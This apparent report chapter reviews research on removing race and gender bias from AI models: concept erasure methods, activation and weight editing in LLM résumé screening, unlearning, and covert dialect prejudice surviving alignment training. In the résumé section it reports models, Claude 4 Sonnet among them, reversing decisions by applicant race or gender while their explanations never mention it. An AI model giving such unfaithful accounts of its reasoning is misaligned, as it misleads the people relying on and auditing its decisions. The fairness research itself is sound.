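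Dozens of rounds may be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction from the average male vector to the average female one. This was about as effective as 35 rounds at keeping linear classifiers from recovering gender, and it disturbed the other relationships between words less.

### Why the averages matter

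Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* why one step can be enough. They proved that giving every group the same average vector is necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from achieving a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for any convex loss function, such as cross-entropy.

The proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. When the loss is convex, giving every member of a group that average score produces an average loss no higher than that of the classifier's original scores. If the groups have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier. If the average vectors differ, a classifier can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss than the best constant guess by giving a small weight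 to the direction in which they differ.

Many transformations can make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance, among all those that multiply by a matrix and add a constant:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the original vector and μ is the average of all vectors. The matrix W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part in the directions where the groups' rescaled averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result, which is the part of x that a linear classifier could use to predict the group.

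Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and each person is represented by a vector of two numbers. The second number is unrelated to gender and averages zero. The first equals the second plus 1 for women, and the second minus 1 for men. A woman might have the vector (3, 2) and a man (1, 2). Deleting the direction between the women's average vector and the men's turns both vectors into (0, 2). LEACE turns both into (2, 2), because it uses the second number to estimate how much of the first comes from gender.

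After LEACE was applied to the biographies, linear classifiers could do no better than guess people's gender. The profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on the altered vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. Retraining undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, even though linear classifiers still could not detect gender.

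### Four points that defeat linear erasure

Linear erasure removes only the differences between groups that show up in their averages. Suppose group A consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying a point's two coordinates still identifies its group, because the product is 1 in group A and −1 in group B.

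A straight line can put three of the four points on the correct side, but the fourth then falls so far on the wrong side that the average loss is no lower than for a constant guess. A neural network with one hidden layer can separate the groups by computing |x + y|, which is 2 for group A and 0 for group B. If a developer linearly erases an attribute from one layer of a network, later layers may therefore make it linearly readable again. For this reason, Belrose and colleagues also devised a procedure that applies LEACE to every layer in turn.

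He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same weakness in real data. They applied LEACE to four vision models' representations of CelebA's celebrity photographs. They then trained probes, small classifiers that test whether representations contain a given piece of information. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random person who has the attribute than to one who does not, so guessing gives 0.5. On new photographs, linear probes averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, depending on the vision model, while small neural-network probes averaged between 0.86 and 0.90.

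### What nonlinear erasure costs

To stop every possible classifier from detecting group membership, an eraser has to give every group the same distribution of representations. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that this can't be done in general without destroying other information, unless the eraser's designer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form. Researchers have still made progress on ordinary representations.

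Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use density matching. The developer chooses how many dimensions of the vectors to keep, and the program searches for the projection that makes the groups' distributions most alike. It measures the remaining mismatch as follows:

D² = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2S(A, B)

S is the average similarity between two vectors drawn at random from the groups in brackets. Similarity follows a bell curve, falling from 1 towards 0 as the distance between the vectors grows. With this choice, D² is zero only if the distributions are identical. For the four points above, with a bell curve of variance 2, S is about 0.57 within each group and 0.37 between them. D² is then about 0.40, so the method detects a difference that comparing the averages would miss.

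Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain why some earlier nonlinear methods failed. Those methods computed a richer set of features from each vector and then erased the attribute linearly from that set, so a classifier could still recover it from nonlinear patterns in those features. Obliviator trains a network to reduce every smooth statistical dependence between the vector and the attribute while preserving dependence on the original vector and, optionally, on the task labels. It then rearranges the result to bring out the useful information, and repeats both steps. Because the erasure is gradual, Akbari and colleagues can also track how much useful information is lost at each stage. They found that erasure did less damage to the representations of more capable language models.

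In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train two networks together. An encoder turns the original vector into an erased one, and a decoder learns to rebuild the original from the erased vector plus the person's recorded gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder doesn't need to pass it on. Training also penalizes any statistical dependence between the erased vector and gender. Simai and colleagues prove that if the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly and no dependence remains, the erased vector keeps everything except gender, and no classifier of any kind can recover gender from it.

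The guarantee applies to an ideal that real training only approximates. It also assumes that gender is statistically independent of everything else in the original vector. Biographies violate this assumption, since most nurses are women. In a simulation, small violations did little harm.

The table shows how well new classifiers could identify gender and profession from BERT's representations of the biographies. The figures in the first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the approximate figures in the remaining rows come from Simai and colleagues.

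| Method | Gender identified | Profession identified |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56% | 61% |
| Encoder and decoder | 56% | 74% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time, so all of these methods erase nearly all the gender information that the classifiers could find. They differ in how much else they remove. Density matching lowers accuracy on professions by between 14 and 26 percentage points, and the newest method lowers it by about 6, though the two teams' figures are not strictly comparable. Erasing dialect from tweets removes less of the other information. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests, an older method called FaRM reduced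 the accuracy of identifying dialect from 88.0% to 53.7%, while accuracy on the tweets' mood fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. Gender is probably harder to separate from profession than dialect is from mood.

### When the attribute and the answer go together

Part of this cost is unavoidable. Suppose a representation contains a single number, 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and that there are equal numbers of women and men. If 90% of the women are nurses and 10% of the men are, the women's average is 0.9 and the men's is 0.1. Linear erasure has to make these averages equal. The only way to do so while keeping nurses 1 point above surgeons within each gender is to raise every man's number by 0.8 relative to the women's:

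| | Surgeon | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0 | 1 |
| Man | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The two largest groups, male surgeons and female nurses, are now only 0.2 apart, so a little noise will make them hard to tell apart. The number now also separates male nurses from female nurses. He and colleagues prove that if the attribute and the answer are associated, even perfect nonlinear erasure of the attribute across the whole population must either destroy the information about the answer or leave the attribute detectable among people with the same answer.

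He and colleagues tested the consequences on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Only 1,423 images showed a tube, and 1,253 of those also showed a collapsed lung. The researchers compared LEACE with their own variant, which removes only the differences among patients with the same diagnosis.

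| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung (linear classifier) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made treated collapsed lungs harder to detect than untreated ones. The variant avoided most of this damage and hid the tube about equally well within each diagnosis, though neither method hid it completely. On the celebrity photographs, the variant helped only where the two attributes were strongly associated. Using the variant also requires deciding what to protect. In the biographies, it would let a representation reveal that a nurse is probably a woman, but not whether a particular nurse is one.

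### Information present and information used

A probe can recover an attribute from a representation even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a loan model's last layer receives one number for income and one for gender, and multiplies income by 2 and gender by 0. A probe can recover gender perfectly, but gender has no effect on the decision. The information is still a risk, because a bank that retrains the last layer on prejudiced past decisions may give gender some weight.

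Belrose and colleagues tested whether language models use the grammatical information in their representations. They erased the parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT at a time and let the remaining layers finish predicting the missing words. Erasure had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11, although previous research had found that probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers. A model therefore doesn't necessarily depend on information most in the layer where it is easiest to read. They also erased parts of speech from every layer of Meta's language model LLaMA 7B. Its average loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The difference is good evidence that the model uses this information.

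A model cannot use group information that has been erased, but its decisions can still be unfair. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that making a classifier oblivious to an attribute does not in general guarantee equal opportunity. If a representation is statistically independent of race, any decision based on it alone will satisfy demographic parity, meaning it selects each group at the same rate. This can be unfair when one group has greater need.

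Perfectly erasing race from the inputs of the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness would have reduced Black patients' share of the extra-care places from 17.7% to about 12%, their share of all patients. Selecting patients by illness would have raised their share of the places.

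## Does editing a language model's activations or weights make its decisions fairer?

Researchers designed most erasure methods for systems that turn a text into a single vector and pass it to a small classifier. A language model that screens job applicants is harder to correct because it computes activations for every word at every layer, and its prompt may contain pages about the employer as well as the résumé. Developers can change the activations while the model processes the prompt, or they can change its weights permanently. The results matter to employers. In June 2026, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

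### Realistic details bring the bias back

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview applicants for IT jobs. They varied the name and pronouns on 111 real résumés to suggest that the applicant was Black or white, and male or female. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles.

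With short, simple prompts, the instructions against bias seemed to work. Four open models selected Black and white applicants for interviews at rates that differed by about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, although the instructions had not changed. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

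Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta's culture and they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote a short explanation before answering, but returned when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective. An employer who tested only one of these prompts could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

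The gaps always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted those statements. The models were not simply doing as they were told either, because one of the four instructions explicitly forbade discriminating for or against historically disadvantaged groups.

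Other audits mostly found bias in the same direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that models released since 2024 either showed no racial gap or favoured Black applicants by up to 3 points, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men over women by 1.9 points. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found an advantage for Black and female candidates across 29 models and 177 occupations. One exception is an audit of more than 360,000 résumés, described in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), in which leading models gave Black women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

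Hiding names would not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks made the résumés anonymous and added a line saying the applicant belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one in the same two cities (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges.

The models' written explanations did not reveal this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either. One of these résumés described a military IT specialist with about 20 years of experience. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model wrote that the applicant's skills would transfer to a technology company and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it cited a lack of experience at modern technology companies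 and rejected him. Language models often omit factors that affected their answer from their reasoning, so a recruiter who read only these explanations would have found nothing wrong.

### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks corrected the open models with affine concept editing, which moves every activation to a neutral point between two groups. To find that point, they ran each model on a separate collection of short, artificial scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, with people of different races and genders. At each layer they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They divided each number in the result by how much it normally varies, so that naturally large numbers did not dominate, and scaled the whole to length 1. This gives a direction u for race and another for gender. The midpoint b lies halfway between the two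 groups' averages along u. The edit then changes each activation v as follows:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose that activations have only two numbers, that u is (0.6, 0.8), and that the groups' averages lie at 0.5 and 2.5 along u, so the midpoint b is 1.5. The activation (3, 1) lies at 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along u, which is 1.1 above the midpoint. Subtracting 1.1 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (2.34, 0.12), which lies at 1.5. The edit moves every other activation to 1.5 as well, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart.

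Deleting the direction would instead set the activation's component along u to 0, giving (1.44, −1.08). This is a larger change, and it can produce activations unlike any the model normally computes. Karvonen and Marks found that deletion left the Gemma-3 models too damaged to give valid answers.

With the edit applied to every word at every layer, the remaining gaps were usually under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked when only the college revealed an applicant's race, even though the direction came from scenarios that indicated race in other ways. This is good evidence that the models were reacting to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

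The table shows two possible side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and the interview rates come from the realistic prompts.

| | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
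| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this can hardly explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B in the last row. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising only the lower group's rate would raise the average by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add another 6. The edit therefore probably raised this model's interview rate for all groups. With simple prompts, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

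A model may also judge groups differently even when it selects them for interviews at equal rates. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction in models' activations that represents expertise, and showed that pushing activations along it changes hiring decisions. The models hired applicants of different races and genders at similar rates, but the internal signals that influence hiring differed between the groups. A different prompt or a stricter threshold might therefore make the decisions unequal.

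### Race subspaces that depend on the prompt

Two months earlier, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had published less encouraging results in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented university and job applications. Each listed a few qualifications and a name that suggested the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or white. Gemma admitted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants with the same qualifications. LLaMA favoured Asian and Latino applicants.

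Instructions to be fair made the models' decisions worse. Telling Gemma not to discriminate more than doubled its bias in hiring. When told that race and other characteristics must not influence the decision, it rejected every job applicant. In the admissions task, most such instructions made LLaMA accept almost everyone. A model that rejects everyone treats the races equally, so Nguyen and Tan also tracked how much each correction changed the overall acceptance rate.

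They then looked for a race subspace, a set of directions in the activations that together represent race. Their search program takes two applicants, say Connor and Lakesha, and replaces the part of Connor's activation that lies in a candidate subspace with the same part of Lakesha's. It adjusts the subspace until the model makes the decision it would have made if Connor's application had carried Lakesha's name. For Gemma, the best subspace had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions. Swapping that part of the activation at the last word of the prompt produced the expected decision in up to 85% of test cases.

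To remove the bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across all races. They measured bias by giving the model the same qualifications under names from all four races and calculating how much its decisions varied. In Gemma, this measure fell by 57% in admissions, from 13.5 to 5.8, and by 38% in hiring, from 8.6 to 5.3. Black applicants went from the lowest admission rate to the highest, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates shrank from 12 points to 5. Deleting the subspace reduced bias more in admissions but made Gemma reject every job applicant. In LLaMA, averaging reduced bias by 32% in admissions and failed in hiring.

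The correction transferred to a new task but not to a new layout. A subspace learned from admissions reduced Gemma's bias in hiring by 63%. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the admissions applications as bulleted lists instead of sentences, the same correction cut the overall acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When they stated each applicant's race explicitly, averaging the subspace reduced the bias, but averaging the entire activation did too, so little of the reduction can be attributed to the subspace in particular.

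### Why do the two studies disagree?

Karvonen and Marks edited larger models than Nguyen and Tan did (12 to 27 billion parameters, compared with 2 or 3 billion), and larger models may represent race more consistently. Nguyen and Tan suggest that their correction worked less well in LLaMA because LLaMA's representation of race was weaker.

The way each team found its directions probably matters too. Karvonen and Marks averaged activations over many scenarios and all the words in them, which should cancel out anything specific to one prompt. Nguyen and Tan trained their subspace to reproduce particular yes-or-no decisions, at one layer and one word, using prompts with the same wording. With 500 dimensions to choose from, the training could include features that helped with those prompts but had little to do with race. Karvonen and Marks also applied their edit at every layer, so any signal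 left after one edit was edited again at the next layer.

Finally, the teams measured different things. Karvonen and Marks report the difference between two groups' interview rates, in which opposite errors cancel. Suppose a model reads 100 résumés under both a Black name and a white name, and the name changes its decision on 20 of them, 10 in each direction. The gap in interview rates is zero, but Nguyen and Tan's measure would count all 20. A model with a remaining gap under 2.5 points could therefore still decide unfairly on more than 2.5% of applicants.

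None of this fully explains why the original biases ran in opposite directions. The models' age and the way the prompt reveals race may each be part of the reason. When Nguyen and Tan stated race openly, Gemma accepted 19% of white applicants and 57% of Black applicants, reversing the preference it had shown when only names revealed race. Neither team varied the possible causes one at a time, so an organisation that wants to use either method has to test it on its own model and prompts.

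### Removing stereotypes but keeping recognition

A model sometimes needs information about race or gender, for example to translate a text about a woman correctly. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2026) tested whether they could remove stereotypes from Gemma-2-9B without damaging its ability to recognize race and gender. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. Setting a feature to zero removes it from the model's computation.

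The model had to match names, and then occupations, with a race or gender. The name tasks tested recognition. In the occupation tasks, Shan and Mueller counted any departure from an even split between groups as bias. This standard is debatable because it would also penalize a model that accurately reported who does which job.

The researchers chose which features to remove in two main ways. Attribution picks the features that most affect the model's answer, and correlation picks those that are most active when a particular group is present. Removing the features that attribution linked to names and gender cut gender bias by 6.1% and slightly improved the recognition of names. Doing the same for race cut racial bias by 34.2% but reduced recognition by 2.1%. The choice of features was crucial, since removing only the race features that both methods had picked could raise racial bias by more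 than 95%.

The features that attribution selected responded mostly to formal language and technical terms, not to explicit mentions of race or gender. Shan and Mueller think the model used these as signs of competence and associated them with particular groups. If so, a filter for words about race would miss much of what produces the stereotype. The improvement was also uneven, with racial bias falling for engineers, developers and sheriffs but rising for janitors and carpenters.

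In another task, the model matched occupations with levels of education, and Shan and Mueller compared its answers with US labour statistics. Removing the features picked by attribution increased the error by 75.5%. The model then answered "bachelor's degree" for almost every occupation, even for counsellors, whom it had mostly given master's degrees before. It had lost the information that distinguished one occupation from another, so it gave a common answer. Removing the features picked by correlation reduced the error by 30.7%. The results probably differ because occupations really do require different qualifications, so this task depends on knowledge that the model should keep.

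In *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) intervene later in the computation. They look for words that lead a model to assume a particular group, such as "cheerleader" and "nurturing" for gender in Llama 3.1. They then take the activations just before the model calculates its next word, find the ones that contribute most to these assumptions, and hold them constant. They report less bias with little loss of performance in three models. But the earlier steps are unchanged, so the method is closer to filtering the output than to changing what the model has learned.

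### A test that simple word deletion can pass

Many studies test such methods on Bias in Bios, the collection of web biographies used in several of the erasure experiments, and Simai and colleagues still used it in 2026. In one popular version, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using the activations of a small language model. All the professors in its training data are men, and all the nurses are women. The classifier is then tested on biographies in which gender and occupation are unrelated.

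A method called SHIFT raised a classifier's accuracy on this test from 63% to 93%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data. SHIFT breaks activations into features, as Shan and Mueller did, and a person decides which of them are irrelevant to the task. To get this result, SHIFT's developers removed 55 features and retrained the classifier.

Other researchers later showed that simpler methods can do about as well or better on this test. Ten of the 55 features came from the point where the model has looked up each word but not yet processed its context. Removing only those ten, without retraining, gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for all 55. The researchers then tried deleting pronouns and titles such as "she" and "Mr" from the biographies instead of removing features. A classifier trained on the edited biographies was 93.7% accurate.

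SHIFT may still be useful because it can reveal a shortcut that nobody has noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing which ones to delete. But a high score on this version of the test shows only that a method can stop a classifier from relying on a few obvious words. It is little evidence that the method would work on stereotypes that depend on the meaning of a whole passage, or on decisions like those in the résumé experiments.

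### Editing the weights

An edit to the activations has to run every time someone uses the model, and the bias returns if they switch it off. Changing the weights avoids this, which matters for open models that anyone can download. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, train small editor networks that calculate changes to the weights in a few of a model's last layers. Their method, BiasEdit, uses sets of three sentences, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", the same sentence with "determined", and a meaningless version with "fish". The editor networks learn to minimize this loss:

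L = KL(P_s ‖ P_a) + KL(P_a ‖ P_s) + λ KL(P_m ‖ P′_m)

P_s and P_a are the edited model's probabilities for the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The first two terms are zero when these match. KL depends on which set of probabilities comes first, so including both orders treats the two sentences equally. P_m and P′_m are the probabilities for the meaningless sentence before and after the edit. The last term penalizes differences between them, which helps preserve the model's general language ability, and λ sets the weight of this term.

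Before editing, Llama3-8B preferred the stereotyped sentence about gender 72.3% of the time on StereoSet. BiasEdit reduced this to 49.2%, very close to the ideal of 50%. For race, the figure fell from 65.0% to 53.5%. But the model's fluency, which StereoSet measures by its preference for meaningful sentences, fell by 10 to 13 percentage points. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on language ability as small, which is hard to accept for this model, although fluency in Gemma-2B fell by only about 5 points. Without the last term of BiasEdit's training loss, fluency in GPT2-medium fell by 52 to 62 points.

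Xu and colleagues also replaced the key words in the test sentences with synonyms, and the results cast doubt on what the edit had corrected. Before editing, Mistral-7B preferred gender stereotypes 48.2% of the time on the reworded sentences, compared with 70.2% on the originals, so the original score depended heavily on the exact words. Editing raised the score on the reworded sentences to 58.2%, further from 50%. In Llama3-8B, the edit moved all three scores on the synonym test closer to 50%.

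### Unlearning stereotypes

Unlearning is training that makes a model less likely to produce selected text. Developers first used it to remove private or copyrighted material. Removing a stereotype is different because the model should stop preferring "nurse" after "she" without forgetting the word or learning the opposite stereotype. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes BiasUnlearn, a method that makes stereotyped sentences less probable, trains the model on anti-stereotyped ones, and penalizes changes in its predictions for unrelated text.

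For each stereotyped sentence, the loss that drives the forgetting is:

(2/β) × log(1 + ρ^β)

Here ρ is the sentence's current probability divided by its original probability, and β is a constant. If β is 1, the loss is 1.39 at the start, 0.81 when the probability has halved and 0.19 when it has fallen to a tenth, so less and less remains to be gained from suppressing the sentence further. An older approach rewards the model without limit for getting the text wrong, and can quickly destroy its ability to write.

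Because two of the three aims push the model in the same direction, it can overshoot. To counter this, Liu and colleagues mix some anti-stereotyped sentences into the material to be forgotten. They also check the model on separate examples during training. If its preference for one kind of stereotype falls below 50%, they swap the two sets of sentences for that kind.

They compared the result with BiasEdit and with ordinary training on the anti-stereotyped sentences. The table gives the preference for stereotypes on StereoSet and the change in fluency in percentage points.

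| | Mistral-7B: stereotyped | Mistral-7B: fluency | Llama3-8B: stereotyped | Llama3-8B: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.2% | – | 67.7% | – |
| Anti-stereotyped training | 47.6% | +1.7 | 55.2% | +4.3 |
| BiasEdit | 45.9% | −13.6 | 45.2% | −26.1 |
| BiasUnlearn | 49.9% | −1.4 | 51.7% | −0.4 |

BiasUnlearn came closest to 50% with little loss of fluency. BiasEdit did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, and overshot 50% in both models. Ordinary training looks competitive in this table, but its results carried over poorly to CrowS-Pairs. On that test, Mistral's preference for religious stereotypes started at 69.5% and was 71.4% after ordinary training, compared with 51.4% after BiasUnlearn.

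Liu and colleagues also took the weight changes they had learned on the base versions of Mistral and Llama and added them to the versions trained to follow instructions. This lowered the preference for stereotypes from 65.2% to 53.6% in Mistral and from 66.0% to 50.8% in Llama, with almost no effect on other tasks. They conclude that these models acquire their biases in pretraining and that later training does not remove them.

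The method's near-perfect averages are less impressive than they look because the training changes direction whenever a score drops below 50%. A model can also average 50% by showing strong stereotypes in half of the sentences and equally strong anti-stereotypes in the rest. In a question-answering test, bias fell after unlearning but remained much higher when the text did not contain the answer than when it did. Neither Liu's team nor Xu's tested hiring decisions, so it is unknown whether their models would have passed the résumé test.

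### How often does one correction cause another bias?

Most of these studies measured only the biases they targeted. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested whether reducing one bias affected others, using four techniques on ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. One technique deleted a bias direction from a single layer, another deleted it from the last five layers, a third added instructions and examples to the prompt, and the fourth was BiasEdit. Each run targeted one type of stereotype (gender, race, religion or profession), and the team then tested the model on all four, for a total of 160 runs and 640 evaluations.

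They judged the results mainly by a score that combines fluency with the absence of bias:

score = fluency × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

The variable s is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype. The score improved significantly for the targeted category in about 33 of 160 runs (20.6%), but worsened significantly in about 151 of 480 evaluations of other categories (31.5%). Targeting race, for example, lowered the average score by 3.2 points for professions and by 1.7 points for race itself.

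A loss of fluency also lowers the score, so these figures do not mean that bias against another group grew in 31.5% of cases. Suppose a model has a fluency of 90% and prefers stereotypes 60% of the time, which gives a score of 72. If an edit removes the preference but reduces fluency to 70%, the score falls to 70. However, Chand and colleagues also found many runs in which the preference for stereotypes fell in the targeted category and rose in others.

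BiasEdit lowered the preference for the targeted stereotypes in 72.5% of runs, compared with 45% for prompting, 42.5% for deletion from five layers and 35% for deletion from one. Its effects also varied the most from model to model. When another category was the target, religion showed both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations. Chand and colleagues suggest that models learn religion, ethnicity and gender roles from the same texts and do not represent them separately. But the test has only 78 examples about religion, compared with 976 about race, so chance may explain some of these large changes.

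Spillover can also be helpful. When Lan and colleagues trained BERT to ignore gender and race, its overall preference for stereotypes on CrowS-Pairs fell from 60.5% to 51.9%, even though its results for age got worse. Shan and Mueller found that removing the features that correlated with education reduced gender bias by 4% but increased racial bias by 3%.

Chand and colleagues did not test affine concept editing, which changes activations less than deleting a direction does, so it might cause less spillover. Karvonen and Marks measured only race and gender. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* found that models also penalize disabled job applicants, and nobody has shown whether editing for race and gender would reduce that penalty, increase it or leave it unchanged.

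## Does alignment training remove stereotypes or only stop models voicing them?

Almost everyone who uses a chatbot uses one that has been through alignment training, while few people ever use a model whose activations have been edited to make it fairer. Alignment training follows pretraining and shapes how the model responds. Developers use it to stop models from insulting people or repeating stereotypes, and it works well on direct questions about race or gender. But several studies suggest that the associations behind the stereotypes often remain.

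### How preference training changes answers

Alignment training usually starts with people writing good answers to sample prompts. The model learns to predict these demonstrations the same way it earlier learned to predict web pages. In the next stage, preference training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a person or another model picks the best. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, has the same goal but doesn't need a separate reward model.

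Both methods also penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point, because a model that chases high scores without limit can end up writing nonsense. They aim to maximize:

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π₀ and π are the model's probabilities for each answer before and after the training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its score, then rescales the results to add up to one:

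π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose a model asked to describe an ethnic group gives a stereotyped answer 40% of the time and a respectful one 60%. If the reward model scores the respectful answer 3 points higher and β is 1, training multiplies that answer's odds by about 20, and the stereotyped answer falls to about 3%. Now suppose the model is shown a message written in dialect and asked what job the writer should do. If the reward model scores "cook" and "professor" equally, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged from pretraining.

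In real training, unlike in the formula, all prompts share the same weights, so a change made for one can affect others. A correction might therefore spread from questions about race to decisions that never mention it, but earlier research gives some reason to doubt this. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) cites findings by other researchers that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and that preference training bypasses a model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

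### Praise for a group, prejudice against its dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, documented a correction that did not generalize. They adapted a linguistics technique in which listeners rate the same speaker in two languages or dialects without realizing it is one person. The researchers used pairs of texts such as "I be so happy when I wake up", in African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, and "I am so happy when I wake up", in standard American English. They put each text into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities that a model gave to various adjectives. If "lazy" is twice as probable after the first text, the model associates laziness with the dialect.

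The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, up to GPT-4. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked directly about African Americans, their strongest associations were all positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", but their strongest associations with African American English were all negative. Across the models, these hidden stereotypes most resembled the ones Americans reported to psychologists in 1933, and on average they were even less favourable.

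The dialect also affected decisions. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and were least likely to match them with jobs such as professor or economist. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a single text by the defendant, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of standard English. These trials were unrealistic, but only the language differed systematically between them. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts full of errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or unusual spelling could not adequately explain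 the results.

To see what human feedback had changed, researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompts in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is large, while the change in the second could easily be chance. Hofmann and colleagues are right that human feedback widened the gap between open and hidden stereotypes, but it did so by improving the open ones, and there is no good evidence here that it made the hidden ones worse. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 probably differed in other ways too, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of human feedback. Making models larger did seem to do harm, because larger models showed stronger hidden prejudice against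 the dialect's speakers, even though they processed the dialect better and showed less open prejudice.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know about open racism, so they filter it from the training data and their raters mark it down. But common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

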